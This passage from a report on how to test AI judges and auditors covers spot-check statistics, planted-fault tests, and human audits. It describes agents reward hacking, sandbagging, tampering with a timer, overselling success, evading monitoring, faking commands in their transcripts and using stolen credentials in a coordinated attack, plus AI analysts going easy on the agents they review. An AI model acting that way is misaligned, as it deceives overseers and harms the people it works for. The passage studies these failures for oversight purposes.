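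They derive a condition for when adding the judge is better than testing with human labels alone, and the example judge fails it. The example has a true failure rate of 1% and a limit of 2%. By their formulas, a developer with the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 outputs would still need about 2,430 human labels for an even chance of passing the model, compared with about 530 using human labels alone. The judge makes the test worse because the uncertainty about its false-alarm rate is large compared with the one-point difference the developer is trying to establish. It would help only if its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to below about 0.45%.

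### The ordering agent whose judge flagged nothing

The formula cannot correct a flag rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent was already in use, but the study used generated test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, weighted towards difficult situations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures. An analyst who read the same conversations in full confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, catching 0 of 23 defects puts the gate's sensitivity below about 13%.

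When the flag rate is zero, the correction formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever sensitivity the team assumes. But if the gate cannot flag this kind of defect, its true sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the flag rate provides no information about the agent.

Part of the cause was that the gate did not use the AI judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent gave no response, crashed or broke a fixed rule. The judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote such notes for 125. Of these, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice because the scoring scheme had no suitable category. In tests where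 a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order anyway, the judge recorded failures as brand-voice problems.

A small spot check would probably have exposed the gate's failure. Even if only 10 of the 100 conversations had contained a defect, reading 20 at random would have found at least one about 90% of the time. Reading the judge's own notes would have been even quicker. The figure of 23 is uncertain because only one analyst labelled this batch. It may well be too low, since when Zhang and colleagues had two people label a separate sample, each missed defects that the other found.

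### Methods for rarer failures

Several methods from 2026 get more out of each label, but each depends on an additional assumption.

In an adaptive audit, the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to check next and when to stop. For example, an auditor who finds two wrong verdicts on responses written as stories will want to check more stories, and may stop once the problem is clear. Ordinary statistical tests are not valid for this kind of audit, because someone who keeps looking and stops at a convenient moment can make almost anything appear significant. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

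Suppose the judge must be right at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of cases, and the auditor suspects that it is right only 60% of the time on stories. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each wrong verdict multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each correct one by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Three wrong verdicts in five cases bring it to about 28, which is strong evidence of a problem. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases in their experiments.

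An adaptive audit cannot estimate the judge's average error rate, because the auditor deliberately chooses difficult cases. A clean audit shows that the judge is sound across all sizeable groups only if the auditor's search would eventually have found any weak group. Adaptive audits are therefore more useful for confirming a suspected weakness than for ruling weaknesses out.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate of failures that are too rare to sample by making them more common and then calculating the original rate. Its main example is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, writing code to compare two secret tokens. A careless comparison can leak information through its running time, and additional training had made the model avoid such comparisons. The model typically produced no failures in 2,000 attempts,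 which by the rule of three shows only that the rate is below 0.15%.

The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each next word fragment before and after this training. They then reversed and exaggerated the change to produce a version that failed often. They used an unlabelled scan to find how far they could exaggerate it before failures became so common that the pattern broke down. They labelled about 1,000 outputs at that point, used the failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate was changing, and extrapolated to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct sampling, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another was five times too high.

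Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method only on Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code. The method requires the token probabilities of both versions of the model, which outside auditors often cannot get. It estimates how often a model fails, not how often a judge misses the failure. That failure rate could still help with a spot check, because a judge that flags far fewer failures than expected is probably missing some. But in these experiments, a program identified the failures. If the AI judge being checked had labeled them instead, its blind spots would have distorted the estimate.

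Li and colleagues address kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. They build on a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The simplest estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 500 checks of a judge turned up four kinds of error exactly once each, the chance that the next check would reveal a new kind would be about 4/500, or 0.8%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a developer looks at it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough.

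They tried the method on records of coding agents at work, with the aim of showing that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Checking every session against ground truth took 3,045 labels on average. Letting an imperfect judge do part of the work reduced this to 896, but required 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. (Another AI model had provided the "ground truth", so the experiment tests the statistics and not the quality of the labels.)

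This method assumes that test tasks resemble deployment tasks, or differ from them in a known way, and that someone can tell whether two failures are of the same kind. It also treats all unseen failures alike. A disastrous kind of failure that occurs once in a million sessions adds almost nothing to the probability, so a low limit does not protect against it.

### The verification tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a result about calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's reported confidence and its actual accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The paper does not prove the broader claim that spot checks become hopeless as models improve.

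Let m be the number of labelled cases and ε the model's error rate. Let L be a limit on how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. When the cases come from a passive random sample, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee in estimating calibration error is proportional to

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

Wang shows that a simple method achieves this rate and that no method can beat it by more than a logarithmic factor. Because the error in the estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary failure rate.

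Better models are harder to audit in the sense that, with a fixed number of labels, the uncertainty falls more slowly than the error rate ε. Keeping the uncertainty no larger than the error rate requires about L/ε² labels. With L = 1, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 labels at an error rate of 1% and a million at 0.1%. Wang also finds that with fewer than about 1/ε labels, no method can reliably detect miscalibration as large as the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, this threshold is about 100 labels.

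On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest measurable difference at about 0.028 for calibration error (the formula gives 0.025 with the stated inputs) and 0.006 for accuracy. Auditors can reduce the worst-case error by choosing which confidence levels to test. The error is then proportional to the square root of ε/m and no longer depends on L.

Confirming that a judge's suspicion scores are calibrated takes far more labels than estimating its accuracy. This matters when a team treats the scores as probabilities, for instance by sending only outputs that score above 1% to human reviewers. If the scores are miscalibrated, that rule may let through many more bad outputs than the team expects. The earlier arithmetic still applies to counting the judge's misses.

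Wang also proves that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error without true labels, even with another AI model as judge. The proof compares two situations with identical inputs and outputs but different correct answers. It therefore does not apply to a judge with independent knowledge of the correct answers, though a team would need some true labels to know it had one.

### Tasks without ground truth

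For some tasks, nobody can provide ground-truth labels. People may disagree about whether an essay is good or whether a reply breaks a vaguely worded policy. The correct verdict on a long-range forecast or a research plan may not be known for years. Conceptual safety research, which Carlsmith was less confident people can evaluate, often has the same problem.

Collecting more verdicts from a judge does not help separate its bias from real differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in judges that compare answers in pairs. If a judge usually prefers elaborate answers, those answers may really be better, or the judge may be biased towards elaboration. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model with one term for each answer's quality and another for the judge's bias. But raising the estimated quality of every elaborate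 answer and lowering the estimated bias by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the result depends on what the analyst assumed. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

They suggest obtaining a few trusted labels, at least ten for each judge and task, and applying the correction only if it improves agreement with them. Another option is to show the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. Since the quality is the same, any consistent preference between them must be bias. This method works only for biases that someone has thought of and can test without changing the content. The correction helped five cheaper judges select the best answers but did not help the strongest ones, which showed little bias of this kind.

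A team can also ask a panel of experts for verdicts, but the spot check then measures agreement with that panel. This is why Feng and colleagues name subjective tasks as an unsolved problem for their test. If experts split 70 to 30 on a typical case, a judge that always sides with the majority will still disagree with a randomly chosen expert 30% of the time, and the team can't tell from a count of disagreements how many come from the judge's errors. Parts of the work may have checkable answers, such as whether a cited source exists or a calculation is correct, but a judge can get all of these right and still be wrong about whether a research plan will work.

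## Testing a judge on cases with known answers

Finding enough bad outputs to estimate a judge's sensitivity can take thousands of labels if the outputs are sampled at random. A tester can get bad outputs much faster by making them or by using cases that people have already labelled. The correct verdicts are then known in advance, so counting the judge's misses takes little more work than running it. But these cases may not resemble the ones the judge is given in real use.

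### How to plant errors

Software engineers have long tested their own tests this way. In mutation testing, they put small bugs into a program and count how many its tests catch. The same procedure works for an AI judge:

1. Choose the fault types, and treat each way an output could go wrong as a separate type.
2. Take an output known to be good, copy it, and insert one fault into the copy.
3. Mix the faulty copies with clean outputs. Include some outputs with harmless edits, to catch a judge that reacts to any sign of editing.
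4. Hide which is which. Show the judge one case at a time, with the instructions and evidence it would have in real use.
5. Count the catches separately for each fault type, and count the false alarms on the clean cases.

A judge that catches all 35 test faults of one type could still miss up to about 9% of all faults of that type, by the rule of three, so each type needs a few dozen examples.

The test set needs clean cases as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a judge could score perfectly by flagging everything. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained an AI auditor to investigate models with a planted hidden behavior. Under their early reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. A better reward scheme helped, but they still had to include models with no planted behavior to keep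 false alarms low.

It is easy to test a judge with a tidier prompt than the one it gets in real use, and the results may then not show how well it judges real cases. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that verdicts on systems of several AI agents can depend on how the evaluation is set up, including what the judge sees.

Someone also has to check the cases by hand, because supposedly clean cases may contain errors. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors by changing a fact in the source passages that models used to answer questions. In one passage, a 48% rise in basketball attendance became 35%. The models then wrote fluent answers that repeated the false figure, and judges compared those answers with the original passages. The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that followed the altered passages. They also flagged some answers that had avoided the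 planted claim, which looked like false alarms. But when people reviewed 25 of these, they found no genuine false alarms, only answers that contained other errors, were mislabeled, or were unclear cases.

The planted cases can be defective too. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a length limit that silently cut off one model's text in a set of generated test cases, which produced a false result about judges. Four further checks, including larger samples and a replication, made the result more convincing, and only manual checking exposed the error.

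### Eight kinds of clinical error

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the procedure to AI agents that work in a simulated hospital records system, looking up laboratory results and ordering drugs, tests and referrals. The study began with 193 correct runs, each of which had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri made 416 copies with one fault each, covering eight fault types, and 60 copies with harmless edits. Six open-weight models then judged every run separately. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download. These six are weaker than the best models of late 2026.)

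Ghafouri scored the judges by taking the share of faulty copies they flagged and subtracting the share of clean runs they flagged. A judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. They flagged 56% of the clean runs, so a tester who counted only catches would have concluded that they could find about half of those faults. Judges given the full record of actions, the hospital data and the agent's reasoning scored 0.75 across all faults. The hospital data helped a lot, but the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made the judges worse at noticing misreported values.

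The table shows the percentage of planted faults that each method caught. The judges had the full record.

| Planted fault | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
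| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All faults | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The benchmark's grader is a program that compares answers with a reference and applies rules to the orders. It caught 91% of the faults, more than the judges did, but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Its catch rate depends on the mix of faults, so if Ghafouri had planted 380 skipped checks instead of 38, the same grader would have caught 50% of the faults.

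The gap also affected ordinary runs. The rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

Combining the rule-based checker with the judges' majority vote raised detection to 97% without using the benchmark's reference answers. The two methods have different weaknesses: the judges caught every wrong code, which the rules could not detect, but often accepted misreported values. Judging by the figures for each type, the dozen or so faults that both methods missed were all misreported values. Adding more judges helped much less. The six together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone.

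The 97% figure is probably too high. Ghafouri both wrote the rules and chose the faults, so the rules may do worse on faults that someone else chooses. The study also could not measure the checker's false alarms on clean runs, because a run had to pass the checker to count as clean.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed rules with a second judge in scoring 9,218 agent runs. The rules flagged suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output, and the second judge, from a different model family, examined the evidence. This removed 143 positive scores, about one for every 64 runs. The method checks only for undeserved credit, and only in scores that a rule flags.

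The judges' explanations showed why some faults got through. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge had rated a run safe, its explanation noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record, but the judge did not treat this as a reason to flag the run. Clearer instructions might fix this. MedGemma, which its developer tuned for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none. Nine cases are too few for a precise rate, but the difference is relevant to a hospital choosing a judge.

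A test with planted faults doesn't measure how common faults are in practice, so the tester has to estimate that separately. Most of the runs in this test were faulty. If only 1% of real runs were faulty, three out of four warnings from the strongest judge would be false.

### RAND's test kit for judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of building such a test. The free software, from the American research organization RAND, takes a benchmark and a judge and generates test cases. It rewrites some responses to break the marking criteria, which should change the verdict, and alters only the layout, wording or length of others, which should leave the verdict the same. To test judges of agents, it edits the agents' transcripts step by step to introduce or remove a violation.

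Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable in every setting. Llama 4 Maverick gave the expected verdict 79% of the time on a test about national security and public safety, but only 53% of the time on student essays marked from 1 to 6. On agent transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 planted violations, while the other three judges caught 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake more often, failing 4 of 16 transcripts that met the criteria.

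These samples are too small to rank the judges, with ten source responses for each test on the other three benchmarks. The finding that layout changes affect judges more than paraphrasing does is also doubtful. Averaged across judges, agreement with the expected score was 35% on essays with added blank lines and 37.5% on exact duplicates of the originals. Much of the apparent effect of layout may therefore be variation that would appear in any rerun. Testers need a baseline from unaltered duplicates before attributing lower agreement to an alteration.

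The kit also shows that serious misbehaviour is hard to plant automatically. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, mainly because safety training limited what the model would write. They accepted the simpler rewrites without edits. Yet on the national security test, when responses were rewritten to reverse the correct verdict, judges gave the new verdict on only half of them. Either the judges missed half of these changes, or some rewrites did not change the correct verdict.

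### AI auditors on transcripts that people have labelled

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using real misbehaviour that people have already found. METR (2025) built a dataset for this, called MALT, because it was using AI monitors in its evaluations and had no ground truth to check them against. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Reviewers read 2,690 of them and confirmed 1,014 as harmless. METR presumes the unread ones are harmless but estimates that about 6% of them are mislabelled.

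The collection mainly covers reward hacking and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The 103 examples of reward hacking are natural. METR found them by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and using AI classifiers, and then read each one. Most of the sandbagging examples are synthetic. METR instructed a model to sabotage or refuse tasks, then had another model remove any mention of that instruction from the first model's written reasoning.

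When METR set its monitors to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best ones caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. In one missed case, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its program, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that nobody had manipulated the timers.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the pilot's figures as 98% for reward hacking, achieved by GPT-5, and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor in 2025, so newer models do not explain the rise from 87% to 98%.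 There were so few examples of reward hacking that differences between the teams' transcripts could matter a lot. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to read the logs at all, but that kind of failure is easy to notice.

The auditors did better on the natural cases than on the synthetic ones, but nearly all the natural cases are reward hacking and nearly all the synthetic ones are sandbagging, so the result does not show that natural misbehaviour is easier to catch. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while sandbagging may appear only in its reasoning. METR's monitors did worse at detecting sandbagging when they could not see that reasoning.

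At scale, a 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of work for human reviewers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions each. Suppose 2% of 100,000 sessions are bad, and an auditor catches 98% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. The auditor raises 1,960 true alarms and 4,900 false ones. If each alarm takes a person 20 minutes to check, that is almost 2,300 hours of work, more than a year for one full-time reviewer. OpenTools reports a somewhat better ratio from the pilot, with three false alarms for every two real catches.

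Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are unsuitable when a team must catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. They are useful for this only if the team knows the false-alarm rate precisely.

### Planted faults may be easier than real ones

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well AI models find errors planted in economics papers. Early reasoning models found about 30% of them, and eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% figure comes from papers with one error each. The detection rate fell when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers often do. The models' confidence was also too poorly calibrated to show which papers still needed a human reader.

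There is direct evidence that real errors are harder to detect than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers on real mistakes and on contradictions that another model had written into the text. Every system did worse on the real mistakes, possibly because unnatural wording gave the planted contradictions away.

Making the faults look natural doesn't fully solve this. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) asked people to tell AI-written mistakes from those of real students. The participants took 84% of the AI-written submissions for human work and rated them more plausible than the real ones. But 68% of the AI's mistakes were of two kinds, while 28% of the students' mistakes fitted none of the named categories. So a tester who asks a model to write the faults may get convincing examples of only a few textbook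 errors.

A team can compare how well its judge catches planted faults and natural ones by saving the natural failures found in spot checks and running the judge on both sets. If the judge catches 95% of the planted faults and 60% of the saved failures, 60% is the better estimate of how many natural failures it will catch. Even that may be too high, because the failures people found were probably the easier ones to spot.

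### A judge may recognize the test

Planted cases also mislead if the judge treats them differently from ordinary cases. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarizes research in which models inferred they were being evaluated and changed their output, for example by writing more cautiously, but did not necessarily do the task better. Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging. Gupta and colleagues found that a judge's leniency can depend on the consequences mentioned in its prompt, but that is not the same as recognizing a test.

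A mistaken judge that recognizes a test might only take more care than usual, but if a compromised judge recognizes one, its score could be useless for predicting its other verdicts.

Reading a judge's reasoning helps only if the judge writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to find signs in a model's reasoning that it thought it was being evaluated. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with a person in 47 of 50 cases.

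Testers can remove some clues that a case is synthetic. METR ran all its transcripts through the same editing step, including those that needed no changes, so that traces of editing would not distinguish the synthetic cases. A stronger precaution is to plant faults in the judge's real workload and remove them before its verdicts affect anyone. The tester can then compare the judge's detection rate there with its rate in an obvious test. With about 75 faults in each setting, a drop from 95% to 80% would be statistically significant around four times in five. The comparison works only if the judge cannot tell that the faults in its real workload were planted.

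### Faults that nobody has imagined

A test with planted faults covers only the fault types on the tester's list. If Ghafouri's list had omitted skipped laboratory checks, the benchmark's grader would have caught all 378 remaining faults and looked perfect. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge the same limit. Their 99% is the share of errors found under their classification, which they expect to revise and do not claim is complete.

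The list of failures to test for will probably be more complete if people with different expertise write it and if every new kind of failure found through spot checks or incidents is added. Random spot checks are still needed to look for failures the list leaves out.

Some failures are hard to test for with planted cases, even after someone has thought of them. METR expects that capable sandbagging could look just like a weaker model's work, and that some of it would be undetectable from a transcript. A tester could create such a transcript and label it correctly, but it would contain no evidence of sandbagging for the judge to find.

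## Human audits of long or technical work

A spot check works when someone can quickly establish the correct verdict. Nobody knows the correct verdict in advance for a week of agent activity or a finished research project, so a human auditor has to work it out before comparing it with the judge's.

Human audits are slow. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting workpapers, reports auditors' estimates that one of its tasks would take two to twelve hours by hand. If one in 100 of the outputs a judge passes is bad, an auditor must check 299 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At two to twelve hours each, this would take about 600 to 3,600 hours. Most audits therefore cover only a few cases, or a single very large one. Auditors can also make mistakes that no answer key will correct.

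### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in July and August 2026, involved far more text than the auditors could read. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the text of the roughly 1,300 transcripts to 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, three people reading full time would need about 13 years.

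The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents searched every transcript for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rated each example for importance. Others read the top-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote up their conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches. The investigators were therefore relying on an AI judge themselves, since the agents' verdicts largely determined which records a person would look at.

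Some of the analysts' errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing an early figure. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had faked commands in their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this only on the third visit, through follow-up work, and a dedicated search then found it in at least 96 transcripts. That search also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Until the third visit, the investigators also mistakenly thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project, when it was an agent's name.

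Missing records were a bigger problem than misread ones. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and concluded that the selected transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

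Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that their understanding of the incident changed greatly on the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would not have mentioned the faked commands.

The investigators' best checks were on questions with definite answers. On the larger set, an AI analyst traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to an agent. A person can confirm such a match by opening the transcript. The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place. They checked 20 of these estimates against exact times from OpenAI and found them accurate to within a few minutes. They had no similar check on whether an agent had meant to deceive anyone. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise describes AI agents as doing well where progress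 is easy to verify, and much less well on tasks that require strategic judgment or an understanding of adversaries, as audits of misconduct often do.

The AI analysts' accounts of misconduct could be too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not read enough transcripts to verify every anecdote, so they expect this bias also affected their own impressions.

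The investigators saw no sign that either analyst had lied, and noticed no lies elsewhere, but they could not exclude deception. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. The investigators also worried that reading about so much collusion might make the analysts more likely to collude, and they were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a post of the findings on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the investigators could have used another developer's model, which would at least not have been reviewing its own conduct. The findings do not make clear whether they could have.

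The investigators write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They checked the most important claims by hand and tried to make the AI analysts set out their evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. But they also think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Their findings are therefore most credible where someone traced a claim back to the records, as with the faked commands. Claims that a behavior was rare, such as agents trying to deceive people, deserve less confidence because the AI searches may have missed cases.

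Nobody can say how many errors remain in the investigators' account, because there are no known correct answers to check it against. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the correct answers were known, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. Their 25 AI-assisted auditors, who had 90 minutes per case, distinguished sabotaged from honest research with an AUROC of 0.59, which was not significantly better than chance.

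### People miss more when faults are rare

An auditor who reviews outputs that a good judge has passed will see very few faults. This rarity alone can make people worse at noticing faults, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect in people who classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

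Some of this is sensible, because the researchers had told the students how common cancerous cells were, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence before reporting something rare. But an auditor's main job is to find the rare case, and a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm.

At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did, because slightly more than half of the individual answers on those cells were wrong. Voting adds to the errors when most answers are wrong, as it does with repeated runs of a judge.

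Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were feedback cases, for which the app revealed the correct answer after each response. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers kept the same rate in the feedback cases for some users and raised it to 50% for others.

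With feedback at 20%, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. With feedback at 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Rebalancing the feedback this way is worthwhile when misses do serious harm.

The researchers got a better result by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The average probabilities for groups of nine users were too low. In one example, after an initial correction to each person's answers, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells. The researchers used the feedback cases to calculate how much to raise such averages. With feedback at 20%, the groups then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the healthy ones. Groups that gave yes-or-no answers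 missed 28% of the cancerous cells.

Glancing at a cell is very different from reading an agent's transcript for hours, so these figures may not carry over to audits. Real faults are also likely to make up much less than 20% of cases. Suppose only one passed output in 1,000 is bad. If a third of the auditor's cases were feedback cases, and half of those were faulty, about 17% of the cases the auditor sees would be faulty, up from 0.1%. But the feedback cases would take a third of the auditor's time, which is a lot when each case takes hours.

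AI reviewers can also put in more effort when they expect more errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts about company accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. The experimenter truthfully told it the error rate, and each doubling of that rate led to about 1.5 more lookups per draft. Telling an AI reviewer that errors are rare may therefore make its review less careful.

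### An AI's account of its own work can sway a reviewer

Auditors often receive an answer with a description of how an AI produced it, and a confident description might lead them to trust bad work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on five AI overseers. Each overseer had to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendation, which either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The overseers could always see the evidence against a bad recommendation. The researchers varied only whether each customer review named the restaurant it described and how the assistant accounted for its checks, from no account at all to a step-by-step description with explicit claims of verification.

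With their results pooled, the five overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews carried no names, they wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one. The three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two Claude models rose by 8 and 11 percentage points. Qwen was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence did not signal the error.

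The false alarms occurred partly because the reviews did not name the restaurants, a problem cited in the overseer's explanations for about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the names removed that complaint and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most detailed account from 96% to 65%. Even then, the three open-weight models rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. They sometimes treated a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

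Chen and colleagues tested three AI models rather than human overseers, and the errors in their tasks were easy to see, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a polished account can hide a subtle error from a person. The models became more suspicious, but people may not. Earlier research on people, which the paper reviews, found that explanations can make users rely too heavily on a machine. The experiment does suggest that an AI's account can change how readily a reviewer rejects work without making the reviewer any better at telling good work from bad. A team that gives such accounts to its auditors should measure the auditors' misses and false alarms separately, with and without the accounts.

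AI tools can help human auditors by pointing them to the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a tool that cited the relevant court documents raised human reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. But these reviewers were checking specific legal requirements, which is easier than deciding what a thousand agents were trying to do.

### Errors in human labels distort the judge's score

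Teams often use people's verdicts as ground truth when they measure a judge, so human errors change how good the judge appears to be. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the mathematics. Take again the judge that reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose that a person labels all the outputs, recognises 90% of the bad ones and wrongly calls 1% of the good ones bad. That is 109 mistakes, so the labels are 98.9% accurate. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the comparison comes out like this:

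| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says bad | 86 | 103 | 189 |
| Person says good | 499 | 9,312 | 9,811 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge seems to catch 86 of 189 bad outputs, or 45%, when it catches 90%. More than half of the outputs that the person called bad are actually good, and the judge correctly passed most of them. Its measured false-alarm rate hardly changes, because good outputs are so common that a few wrong labels make little difference.

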